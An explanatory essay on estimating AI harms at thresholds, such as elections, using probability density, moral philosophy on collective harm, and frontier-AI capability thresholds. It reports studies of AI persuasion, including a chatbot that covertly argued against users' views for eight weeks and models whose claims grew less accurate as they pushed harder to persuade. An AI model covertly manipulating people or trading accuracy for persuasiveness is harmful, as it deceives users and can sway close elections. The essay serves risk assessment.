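# Assessing AI harms when small average effects matter only at thresholds

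## What is a threshold harm, and how can a small average mislead?

A threshold harm is a harm that occurs only if some total passes a particular level. An election result changes when one side's votes overtake the other's. A bank fails when withdrawals exceed the cash it can raise, and until then its depositors lose nothing. Studies of AI risk seldom observe events like these. They usually report an average effect, which is the mean difference in an outcome between people exposed to an AI system and people not exposed to it. The outcome may be an opinion, a voting intention or a novice's score on a laboratory task, and the difference is often small. We can't tell from the average alone whether such a difference matters for a threshold harm, because that also depends on how close the total already was to the threshold.

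*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment from November 2026 in which a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. Support moved by about one percentage point in the intended direction. The authors regard this as a modest effect, but add at the end of the paper that "effects of this size could matter in a close election."

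A covert campaign can barely change people's views on average and still decide an election, because the result depends on whether the vote count crosses a threshold. Suppose 49.5% of voters would have backed a proposal, and a campaign raises support by one percentage point. The proposal passes with 50.5%. If 40% had backed it to begin with, the same one-point shift would have brought it to only 41%, and it would still have failed.

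### The basic statistical terms

An average effect of one percentage point on a vote means that, for every hundred users, about one more person ended up on the side the covert chatbot argued for than with an ordinary chatbot. This is a net figure, so three people may, for example, have moved toward that side and two away from it.

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. When support goes from 40% to 41%, it rises by one percentage point, but the number of supporters grows by 2.5%.

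Opinion scales have no natural unit, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. On the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used, one standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points, so their main estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is about 0.05 of a point.

Any estimate from a sample is uncertain, and a confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. For the one-point shift in support, the interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The data therefore fit a shift of nearly four points in the intended direction, no shift at all, or a small shift the other way. (On their finer three-question scale the researchers could just distinguish the effect from zero.)

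Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people has an expected harm of one death, even though almost certainly nobody will die and the only other possible outcome is a million deaths.

### Slopes and steps

On a graph of harm against the total, a proportional harm is a slope. Each extra unit of pollution, for example, does a little more damage whatever the starting level. A threshold harm is a step, where the line is flat, jumps at one point, and is flat again. In an election, one more vote decides who governs if the candidates are tied, but it gains a candidate no office or power if they are already 10,000 votes ahead or behind.

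Moral philosophers worked on this contrast long before anyone applied it to AI, usually to decide whether one person's contribution to a collective harm makes any difference. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, separates two kinds of case. In one, thousands of factories release particles that darken the sky. No onlooker could notice the particles from a single factory, but every particle slightly thickens the haze. In the other, a village lives off a small lake. The fish can replace their losses up to some unknown number of extra catches, so most of those catches do no damage, but one catch too many makes the population crash. Kagan calls cases like the lake "triggering" cases because a single act sets off the whole harm. Climate scientists draw a similar contrast, and Helmholtz Klima's *Tipping points* describes parts of the Earth system that do not respond in proportion to the forces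 acting on them.

When harm rises in proportion to the effect, an assessor needs little more than the average effect. Multiplying it by the number of people or particles gives the total harm. When harm occurs only past a threshold, the same calculation can badly overstate or understate the total.

An average is not always misleading, though, as one of Kagan's examples shows. A grocer orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for a new crate each time 25 have sold. Of every 25 purchases, 24 change nothing and one triggers an order for 25 more chickens. A shopper who has no idea how many have sold that day has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, just as if the grocer reordered after every sale. When thresholds are small and evenly spaced, and people can't tell how close the next one is, the average works much as if there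 were no thresholds. An average misleads most when there is one large threshold and people know roughly how far away it is, as in a national election, where observers usually have polls and past results to go by.

### Two opposite errors

A shift of 0.05 on a five-point scale would be trivial in any one person, but it does not follow that it is trivial for the country. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, made a similar point about single votes. He took an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election, at a time when there were about 200 million Americans. Multiplying the chance by the number of people affected gives 2, so the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate is twice the benefit that candidate's victory would bring to the average American. For a voter who counts everyone's interests equally, voting is worthwhile as long as that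 average benefit is more than half the burden of voting. Parfit's general point was that a large number of people affected can roughly offset a small chance. A nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing a million people, even though it may be reasonable to ignore the same risk of killing one person.

If a single vote can be worth counting, so can a small average effect across an electorate, because one percentage point of 100 million voters is a million votes.

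This error differs from the claim, now often made alongside it, that AI persuasion is weaker in daily life than in experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects measured in studies do not carry over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the milder claim that turning an ability to persuade into real influence may be harder than it looks. Both may well be right about the size of the average effect, but they don't address what whatever effect remains would do to a total already close to a threshold.

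Some contests are very close, and the opposite error is to conclude that any measurable effect on voters is therefore a grave threat to elections. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, gives an example from consumer ethics that shows why this doesn't follow. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbor burns the rest for heat. If sales ever passed 18,000 in a month, Richard would print 25,000 for the next one. Crossing that line would have a large effect, but the chance that one more purchase carries sales across it is practically zero, because sales never come near it. The unsold shirts are a buffer, meaning slack that absorbs small changes.

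The example also works for a push larger than one purchase, such as an advertisement that sells 500 extra shirts a month. The best month rises from 16,000 to 16,500, and Richard goes on printing 20,000. Suppose instead that his line is at 15,500, and that sales without the advertisement are equally likely to land anywhere between 14,000 and 16,000. The advertisement then carries sales over the line in every month that would otherwise have ended between 15,000 and 15,500, which is a quarter of all months. The push and the jump in printing are the same size as before, but the density at the threshold is higher. This density is how likely the total is to land close to the line, per unit of the total, before the extra push. It is 1 in 2,000 per shirt near 15,500 and close to zero near 18,000.

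Both errors ignore this density. People who call a small effect negligible in practice treat the density as zero, and people who call it grave treat every contest as a near tie. Parfit was more careful. In a footnote to his estimate for the single vote, he warned against assuming that all patterns of votes are equally likely.

The second error is easier to make in hindsight. Someone who lists the elections decided by a few thousand votes has selected cases in which almost any influence would have been enough, and has left out the contests that the same influence could not have changed. The useful figure is the share of all comparable contests close enough for the shift to change the result.

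Philosophers disagree about how far such knowledge should lower the estimate. Kagan's argument about the chickens relies on the shopper not knowing where the next threshold is. Budolfson replies that people often know enough about buffers in a supply chain to be confident that their own purchase will trigger nothing, and that the expected effect of one act can then fall far below the average effect of all such acts. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends a position nearer to Kagan's. Hedden argues that buffers spread thresholds further apart without removing them, so crossing one is rarer but may do more when it happens. Someone who knows only that a buffer exists still knows little about where the next threshold is.

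Hedden accepts that the expected effect of one more act usually falls as a person learns more about where the line is and what everyone else is doing. It rises only in the rare case where the total turns out to be right at the line. In an election, for example, a one-point shift deserves little concern in a district that polls put at 65 to 35, and much more in one they put at 50 to 50. An assessor who knows only that an election is coming should have a level of concern between those two, weighted by how common each kind of district is.

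### Two meanings of "threshold"

The word has two uses in discussions of AI risk, and they are easy to confuse.

In one sense, a threshold is the point at which a harm occurs. Some thresholds are known exactly, such as the number of votes that election law requires to win. Others are discovered only after they are crossed, such as the number of fish that can be taken from a lake before the stock crashes. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) reserves the term "tipping point" for cases in which change becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold and a small trigger can have large and often irreversible results. A vote count has a threshold but no tipping point in this sense, because reaching the winning number does not produce more votes.

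In the other use, a threshold is a line in a safety policy at which an AI developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports in its *Issue Brief* that the most common type in company frameworks is the capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. The brief explains that developers can test what a model can do more easily than they can estimate the probability and scale of the harm that would follow. Capability is therefore an indirect measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much.

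For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" as abilities at which a model, without further safeguards, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company also sets alert thresholds at lower test results, so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

Harm doesn't necessarily jump at a policy line such as a capability threshold. A model that scores just below the threshold can still cause harm, and crossing it doesn't by itself cause a disaster. People choose where to draw the line and can move it after new evidence. Moving it changes what a developer must do, but it doesn't change the thresholds at which outcomes turn, such as the number of votes needed to win an election.

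Some policies are worded in a way that involves both kinds of threshold. Google's level for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory, covers a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. A persuasion experiment can measure the change in beliefs, but the expected harm also depends on how many people the model reaches and how close the relevant total, such as a national vote, already was to its threshold.

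## How much does a small shift change the chance of crossing a threshold?

A small shift changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen short of the threshold by less than the size of the shift. With Richard's threshold moved to 15,500, for example, an advertisement that sold 500 extra shirts mattered only in months that would otherwise have ended between 15,000 and 15,500. The chance that a shift matters is therefore the chance that the total would otherwise have fallen within that range.

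### From a step to a slope

Let T be the total without the push, c the threshold and d the size of the push, all in the same units. The harm occurs without the push if T is at least c, and with the push if T + d is at least c. So the push causes the harm when T is at least c − d but less than c.

Nobody knows T in advance, but an assessor can draw a probability curve, f, whose height at any point is the density there. The chance that T falls in the strip is the area under the curve between c − d and c. When the strip is narrow, that area is almost a rectangle of width d and height f(c), so

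increase in the chance of crossing ≈ d × f(c).

Suppose forecasters expect 48% support for a ballot proposal that needs 50%, and their uncertainty follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The proposal has a 25.2% chance of passing. The probability density at 50% support is about 0.106 per point, and multiplying it by the size of a push estimates how much the push raises the chance of passing. For a one-point push, the estimate is about 10.6 percentage points, and the exact increase is 11.7. For a push of a tenth of a point, both are about 1.1. For a three-point push, the estimate of 31.9 is well below the exact increase of 37.8 because the curve is not close to flat over a range that wide.

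If the forecasters had known that support would be exactly 48%, a push of one point would have changed nothing and a push of two points would have passed the proposal. Because they don't know, they have to average over all the levels where support might have ended up, and on average each extra tenth of a point adds roughly one percentage point to the chance of passing. If crossing the threshold c does harm of size H, a small push of size d adds about H × f(c) × d to the expected harm, where f(c) is the forecast's probability density at the threshold. Half the push therefore adds about half the expected harm, as with pollution.

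The rule also works when the threshold is uncertain, as with the fish in Kagan's lake. The assessor then replaces f(c) with the probability density of the gap between the total and the threshold, evaluated at a gap of zero.

The rule assumes that the push stays the same size. If each person who moves persuades others to follow, as in a cascade, a small d can grow into a large one. The result also depends on whose uncertainty the curve describes, so a pollster and a visitor from abroad can reach different figures for the same push without either making a mistake.

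### One vote among millions

Political scientists have studied the smallest possible shift in an election, a single vote, for decades. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) applies the same rule to it. The paper expresses the margin between two candidates as a share of all n votes cast. One extra vote moves that margin by 1/n, so its chance of changing the result is the margin's probability density at zero, divided by n.

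If forecasters think every margin from 10% behind to 10% ahead is equally likely, the density is 1/0.2, or 5, and the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is 5/n. A range of ±6% gives about 8/n, and ±2% gives 25/n. Edlin and colleagues find it hard to imagine a forecast more precise than ±2%, and they suggest 10/n as a reasonable figure for close elections, which is 1 in 100,000 with a million voters.

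A single vote can affect the outcome of a large election, even though exact ties almost never happen and officials recount the votes when the result is very close. When the count is close to triggering a recount, each extra vote slightly improves a candidate's chance of avoiding a recount, getting one or winning one. Edlin and colleagues note that adding up these small chances over the range of counts that could lead to a recount gives the same overall chance of changing the outcome as if there were no recounts.

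In a larger electorate, one vote is less likely to decide the election, but the result affects more people. Edlin and colleagues consider an election with a forecast range of ±6% in which a third of the population votes. If the better candidate's victory is worth $10 to each citizen, one vote for that candidate has an expected public benefit of $250, whether the election is in a city or a large country.

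In a US presidential election, voters choose the winner of their state, and the states' electoral votes determine the president. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) therefore multiplied the probability that a state's electoral votes would be necessary for a national win by the probability that the state's vote would be tied if they were. Using forecasts based on polls from a week before the 2008 election, they estimated that a vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the presidency. The average for the whole country was 1 in 60 million.

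No presidential election has ever been decided by one vote, so nobody can check these figures by counting cases. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argue that forecasting models fitted to past elections can still provide an estimate. For a close national election like 1992's, they also estimated the chance that one vote would be decisive at about 1 in 10 million, varying roughly tenfold among states.

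Near misses let an assessor estimate the probability density at a threshold, even if no recorded outcome has landed exactly on it, because the density just beside the threshold is almost the same. Edlin and colleagues mention that more than 500 congressional elections in the past century were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes. Suppose that 1% of some class of elections end that close. That 1% is spread over a range of about 2,000 votes, from 1,000 behind to 1,000 ahead, so the density is about 1 in 200,000 per vote.

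### Why some estimates are absurdly low

Other writers have put the chance of a decisive vote at 1 in a number with dozens of zeros, or even lower. They get such figures by treating each voter as a separate toss of a coin with a known bias. If 100 million voters each have a 50.5% chance of choosing one candidate, that candidate's share is almost certain to be within 0.02 points of 50.5%, and the probability of a tie has more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. If each voter's chance is exactly 50%, the probability of a tie is about 1 in 12,500. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a half-point difference in the bias the modeler assumes.

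The philosopher Jason Brennan used a formula of this kind in a book on the ethics of voting. In a 2012 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *On the Probability of Being Decisive*, Brennan allows that Gelman's group may be right but complains that he has not seen Gelman explain where the rival models go wrong. Edlin and colleagues offer part of an explanation. An even-coin model implies far closer elections than real ones, whose winning margins vary by several percentage points from year to year.

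If people's decisions are modeled as coin tosses, the main uncertainty is about the coin's bias, and adding more tosses doesn't remove it. News, the economy and the weather shift that bias by moving many people in the same direction at once. An assessor who treats a million depositors as a million independent decisions will think the total is predictable to a fraction of a percent. The estimated probability density at the threshold will then be either almost zero or very high, depending on how close the forecast is to the threshold.

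### A floor for the estimate

When there is no good forecasting model, a short proof by the philosopher Toby Ord still puts a lower limit on the chance of a tie. Gelman discusses the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. It applies to single-level elections with two candidates and a simple majority, and its one substantive assumption is that the probability curve for the vote share has a single peak.

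Because the curve has only one peak, there is at least one side of 50% on which it never falls as it approaches 50%. A tie is at least as likely as any single result on that side. With n other voters, there are about n/2 such results, and their total probability is at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. The chance of a tie is therefore at least p divided by n/2, or 2p/n. That is 1/n if the candidates have equal chances and 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance.

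This is a lower bound, and the best estimate can be much higher. For the ballot proposal above, the same reasoning shows only that a one-point push adds at least about half a percentage point to the chance of passing, while the actual figure was 11.7 percentage points.

The floor also falls nearly to zero when the result is almost certain in advance. Gelman tells a reader that he expects 15 to 20 million Californians to vote in a presidential election, and that the chance of a tie there is much less than 1 in 20 million. That is consistent with the proof, because the underdog has only a minute chance of winning California. Another reader adds that if Wyoming, a safe Republican state, were ever evenly split, the Democrat would already have won nationally in a landslide. A tie in one state matters little if it would occur only when the other states have already decided the election.

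### When the line is far away

So far the threshold has been near the middle of the distribution. Many of the worst harms have a threshold far out in the tail, where the effect of the same shift looks tiny or large depending on how one reports it. The table assumes a normal distribution and a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

| Distance from average to line | Chance before | Chance after | Absolute increase | Relative increase |
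|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 53.98% | 3.98 points | 8% |
| 1 | 15.87% | 18.41% | 2.54 points | 16% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 0.60 points | 26% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 0.052 points | 38% |

When the threshold is three standard deviations from the average, the push makes the event 38% more likely but changes the outcome in only about 1 case in 1,900. When the threshold is at the average, the push changes the outcome in 1 case in 25, though the relative increase is only 8%. A headline could accurately describe the effect at three standard deviations as either a 38% increase or an increase of a twentieth of a percentage point.

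Expected harm depends on the absolute increase in the event's probability and on how bad the event is. If an event with its threshold three standard deviations from the average would kill a million people, the push adds about 520 expected deaths. If an event with its threshold at the average would kill 10,000, the same push adds about 400. The rare event is the greater worry here, although the push is about 77 times less likely to trigger it.

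Climate scientists have known about this pattern for decades, because extremes of temperature and rainfall are values beyond a distant threshold. Meehl, Karl and colleagues (2000) note in *An Introduction to Trends in Extreme Weather and Climate Events* that a small change in the mean can greatly change how often extremes occur. The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, gives the example of a rise in average precipitation that turns a 100-year flood into a 25-year flood, which raises the chance of such a flood in any one year from 1% to 4%. On a normal curve, a shift in the mean of less than 0.6 standard deviations would be enough.

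Real floods don't follow a normal curve, and the shape of the curve matters a great deal far from the average. If the tail thins out slowly, disaster is more likely to begin with, and the same shift often produces a smaller relative increase in its chance. Meehl and colleagues describe extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of rare events from the largest observations without needing to know the whole curve. Meteorologists and hydrologists have long records to use it on. Someone assessing a harm that has happened once or never has no such records, and should treat figures like those in the bottom row of the table as rough.

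### A wider spread can matter more than a higher average

An influence can also make crossing a distant threshold more likely by spreading outcomes more widely. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, raising the average by a tenth of a standard deviation increases the chance of crossing it from 0.135% to 0.187%. Increasing the standard deviation by a tenth while keeping the average the same more than doubles the original chance, to about 0.32%.

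On a normal curve, if the threshold is z standard deviations above the average, a small increase in the standard deviation raises the chance of crossing it z times as much as an equal increase in the average. The increase in standard deviation has three times the effect when the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, half the effect when it is half a standard deviation above, and no effect when it is at the average. This is why Meehl and colleagues, citing earlier work by Katz and Brown, claim that spread matters more than the average only for events more than one standard deviation from the mean.

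An influence with an average effect of zero can be dangerous. Suppose it pushes half of all cases up by 0.46 standard deviations and the other half down by the same amount. A study that compared averages would find no effect. Yet the overall chance of crossing a threshold three standard deviations above the mean would rise from 0.135% to about 0.29%, because the upward push raises the chance by far more than the downward push can lower it.

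If each case has its own threshold, as when one person either succeeds or fails at something dangerous, the chance of crossing it depends on the spread among cases. If the threshold applies to a total over millions of people, independent effects in random directions nearly cancel out. The spread of the total widens only when an influence pushes many people the same way at once, in a direction nobody can predict, as might happen if they all rely on one AI system with an unknown bias.

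People also respond to changes in risk, which can move the threshold. Meehl and colleagues give the example of farmers who notice that frosts have become rarer and plant earlier. Their crops may then face as much frost risk as before, or more, even though a calculation that assumed a fixed planting date would have shown a benefit.

### Does one act have the average effect?

The density at a threshold is often hard to measure, but Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan have argued that consumers don't need to know it, because the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all such acts. Kagan's grocer with crates of 25 chickens is one example. In a passage that Budolfson quotes, Norcross imagines 250 million Americans who each eat 25 chickens a year, and an industry that reacts only when 10,000 of them give up chicken, by breeding 250,000 fewer birds. One person who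 gives up chicken has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that drop, so the expected reduction is 25 birds, the number that person would have eaten in a year. Singer likewise considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds as good as the certainty of saving ten.

Suppose production jumps by J each time sales pass a threshold, and the thresholds are S purchases apart. The average effect of a purchase is J/S. The expected effect of one more purchase is J times the probability density of sales at the next threshold. The two are equal if that density is 1/S, which is true when sales are equally likely to be anywhere between one threshold and the next. The density isn't 1/S for Richard's T-shirts, because sales stay thousands of shirts below the threshold at 18,000.

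Budolfson thinks real supply chains are more like Richard's basement than like Kagan's grocer. At each stage some meat goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed, so there is always a little slack to absorb one purchase more or less. Budolfson thinks these buffers can be small as long as they are reliably there at every stage, which makes the chance that a purchase affects the far end of the chain "nearly infinitesimal."

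Even a purchase whose effect reached ranchers might change production very little. Budolfson considers a purchase that raises the price of cattle by one cent. Many ranchers raise as many animals as their budget allows and accept whatever price they get. In a bad year, they may feed the herd less instead of shrinking it. Those who lease grazing land tend to use all their permits whatever the price. So when the chance of crossing a threshold is low, the effect of crossing it need not be correspondingly large.

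Hedden replies that this evidence is about the short run. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money for next year's herd, and may cause some to quit the business or keep investors from entering it. A purchase has only a tiny chance of changing such a decision, but the decision could affect many animals over many years.

### Evidence from the chicken market

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use market data to address the dispute. They begin with large changes in demand, which economists can measure. One published estimate implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise only about 760,000 more, because the extra demand would raise the price and some other shoppers would buy less. The average effect is therefore about 0.76 chickens per chicken bought. The question is whether the expected effect of a single purchase could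 be far below that average.

Their first argument is that the expected effects of the million purchases must sum to 760,000, so if the first purchase had almost no effect, some later one would have to have far more. But a million purchases spread across the country in a week come to fewer than three per supermarket, and the average supermarket sells products from more than 1,000 chickens a week. It would be strange if two more sales at the same store, or sales at distant stores, made a purchase dramatically more effective.

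The other argument uses the slope from the start of this section. Production may respond to sales in large, widely spaced jumps, but no shopper knows how close total sales are to one. Isaacs and colleagues suppose a well-informed consumer who expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of only 10 million. The chance that the total lies in any particular range a million chickens wide is then at most 4%. They also assume that a million extra purchases would never be expected to add more than two million chickens. From these figures they prove that one purchase adds at least 0.76 − (0.04 × 2) = 0.68 chickens in expectation, however unevenly production responds. The minimum would be higher for a less certain consumer.

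They also answer Budolfson's claim that the effect of one purchase gets lost on its way up the supply chain. They argue that such losses reduce the effect of large changes in demand by the same proportion as small ones. If stores sent their orders by carrier pigeon and wholesalers passed them on by skywriting, and each method worked one time in ten, a single order would have a 1% chance of reaching the farm. Only 1% of a million orders would be expected to get through too. Since large changes in demand do affect production, the losses can't be as severe as Budolfson suggests.

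Waste doesn't always work as a buffer either. Isaacs and colleagues compare a store that orders exactly as many chickens as it expects to sell with one that orders a thousand extra. The second store throws away more meat, but both order one more chicken if expected sales rise by one. A buffer protects against a small increase only if it lets the total rise without anyone reacting. Richard, for example, does not react until sales pass 18,000.

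For chickens, this is a good answer to Budolfson. Isaacs and colleagues don't claim that it holds everywhere, and they agree with Budolfson about the T-shirts. In an example they discuss from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, a restaurant chain orders a million chickens every month as long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, as it has for ten years. They calculate that even there, buying one chicken's worth of sandwiches adds more than 0.08 chickens in expectation. But the figure can fall below 0.001 for someone with very precise knowledge that sales will stay within that range.

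The argument also needs the position of the thresholds to be independent of the total. Hedden notes that someone who knows neither can still know that they are far apart, if whoever controls the threshold keeps it away from the total. Hedden sees little reason to expect this in farming, where many producers act separately and none controls world output. It's more plausible in a system with one manager who is paid to maintain a safety margin, such as an electricity grid. There, not knowing the numbers doesn't justify assuming that every position is equally likely, and the record of how often the margin has run out is a better guide.

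A single large threshold is harder to assess because there may be no measured average to start from. Economists can observe how production responds to millions of purchases across many farms, but they can't observe a general response of government to vote share, because a country's government changes only at one threshold. Hedden accepts that voting differs from farming in this way, as polls show roughly how far a race is from the threshold. For such harms, an assessor has to estimate the probability density at the threshold directly.

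### Cases where expected value gives no verdict

Hedden describes two examples in which a collective outcome is terrible, yet multiplying probabilities by values gives no reason to avoid contributing to it.

In one case, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip theirs, everyone goes to heaven forever. If infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. Adding one to a finite number leaves it finite, so no single flip can cross the threshold, and the density there is zero for everyone, whatever they know about the others. Hedden concedes that expected value reasoning can't show that flipping a switch is wrong here. Votes, deposits and chickens are all finite in number, so the example limits the theory more than it limits practical estimates.

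The other example, which could have a practical counterpart, depends on what philosophers call parity. Two outcomes are on a par when neither is better but they aren't exactly equal either. A job in philosophy and one in journalism might be on a par, and adding $100 to one salary need not make that job the better one. Hedden imagines a torture machine with many switches, each under a different person's control. Every flip makes the pain slightly more intense but also changes its type, from burning to throbbing or back. Each state is on a par with the one before, so no flip makes things worse, yet the last state is far worse than the first.

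This case has no threshold to cross, and no single set of numbers ranks the outcomes, so ordinary expected value can't be calculated. Hedden suggests a decision rule that considers every consistent way of filling in the missing rankings. If a person has no idea how many others will flip, each state between the first and the last is as likely if that person flips as if they don't, so those states cancel out. Flipping then only replaces a small chance of the best state with a small chance of the worst. That is a loss under every way of filling in the rankings, so the rule forbids flipping.

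The rule may permit it for someone who knows part of what others will do, and does permit it for someone who knows all of it. Hedden says climate change may have this structure, because a little more warming helps some people and animals and harms others, and these benefits and harms can't be weighed against each other exactly.

### When something else would have crossed the line anyway

A small shift may push a total over a threshold and still make no difference, because something else would have done the same. Philosophers call this pre-emption. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, illustrates it with a story by Bernard Williams. George, a chemist, is offered a job in chemical weapons research. If he turns it down, another scientist will take it and do equivalent work, so George's decision has no effect on the world even though the work itself has a large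 one.

In George's case, the weapons research goes ahead whether or not he takes the job, so the expected difference is zero. This differs from uncertain threshold cases, where one more vote or purchase might be the one that crosses the threshold. If the rival would do more dangerous work than George, taking the job might even reduce the harm.

Complete pre-emption is probably rare, but partial pre-emption is common in markets. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, governments limit total emissions and companies buy permits for their share. When one household uses less carbon, its suppliers need fewer permits, and other companies can buy the spare ones. Venkatesh thinks individual cuts can still help because many emissions need no permit, but expects a one-tonne cut will usually lower the total by less than a tonne.

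In the density rule, d should be the difference between the total with the push and the total that would have occurred without it. Suppose Richard's advertisement sold 500 shirts, but without it a fan site would have promoted them and sold 400. The advertisement's net push is then 100 shirts. If Richard's line is at 15,500 instead of 18,000, and sales are equally likely to fall anywhere between 14,000 and 16,000, the advertisement changes his decision in 5% of months, not the 25% we would get by setting d to 500.

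An experiment usually compares people who used an AI system with people who did not, or who used a harmless version. Outside the experiment, people who didn't use one company's chatbot might use a competitor's, or hear the same message from a human campaigner. If so, the measured average effect overstates what that chatbot adds.

However, the correction depends on what is being assessed. Suppose two chatbots would each replace the other if one were removed, so that only removing both would prevent the harm. An assessor who studied them separately would clear both and miss the harm they cause together. An assessment of a single product should subtract the harm its replacement would cause, but an assessment of an industry-wide rule should subtract only the harm that would remain under the rule.

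### Judging an effect by the closest past contest

In 2008, Al Franken won a US Senate seat in Minnesota by 312 votes out of some 2.8 million, as one of Gelman's readers recalls. The first count had put him 215 votes behind. Now that the final margin is known, it's easy to say that influencing just over 300 people could have changed who held the seat, and that influencing 0.1% of voters, or about 2,800 people, would have been far more than enough.

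Nobody knew the margin before the election. If a forecast had put it within ten percentage points either way, each extra vote for one side would have had a 5 in 2.8 million chance of changing the result by Edlin and colleagues' formula, and 312 extra votes would have had a chance of about 1 in 1,800. With a forecast of ±2%, the tightest that Edlin and colleagues can imagine, the chance would still have been only about 1 in 360. Now that the margin is known, it is nearly certain that 312 votes changed the result, although the size of the influence is the same in all three cases.

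Hindsight can also make a risk look smaller than it was. After a candidate wins by 15 points, a small influence seems obviously harmless, though the forecast may have given it some chance of changing the result. Hedden explains both errors by noting that someone with complete information would know whether the total was right at a threshold, so for that person the chance that one more act matters is either 0 or 1. In most cases it is 0, so a few famous exceptions are weak evidence about the risk from the next small push.

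An assessor can still estimate the density from past results if they count Franken's race alongside all the Senate races that were forgotten because they weren't close. They can then use a forecast for the next race to raise or lower that estimate.

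## How much does AI persuasion move people in experiments and in ordinary use?

The chance that AI persuasion changes an outcome depends on how far it moves people, and measurements of this vary widely. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a universal basic income by about 1 percentage point. In the same experiment, one open conversation on the subject moved other participants' support by 21 points.

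The 21-point figure is an effect per conversation, averaged over people who had just had a persuasive conversation. The 1-point figure is an effect per user, averaged over everyone who used the covert chatbot, including people who never heard its argument.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) explains why persuasion in experiments and in ordinary use can differ so much. It draws on the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to have the conversation. This guarantees that they receive the message, so the experiments measure only whether they accept it. Real campaigns, by contrast, spend heavily just to get voters' attention.

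Reach is the share of the relevant population that is actually exposed to the influence. If an argument has no effect on people who never meet it, then

effect per user = reach × average effect on the people reached.

If a conversation moves support by 21 points and one user in twenty has such a conversation, the average effect across all users is about 1 point. The average across a whole electorate would be even lower, because many voters don't use the system.

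### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments. Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Across all models and methods, agreement ended up 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise agreement by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

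Average agreement with a statement can rise by 10 points without the share of supporters rising by 10 percentage points. On a scale from 0 to 100 where scores above 50 count as support, nobody becomes a supporter if everyone moves from 30 to 40. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, they all switch from opposing the statement to supporting it.

The models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about, added less than half a point. But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told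 to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

People are harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the work by Vargiu and Nai (2025), puts the effect at 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale of candidate preference. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs found shifts of more than 10 points, probably because fewer people had firm opinions about the measure.

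Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking with that candidate's chatbot than after talking with the rival's.

| Election | Candidate | Difference in stated vote | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 points | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
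| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
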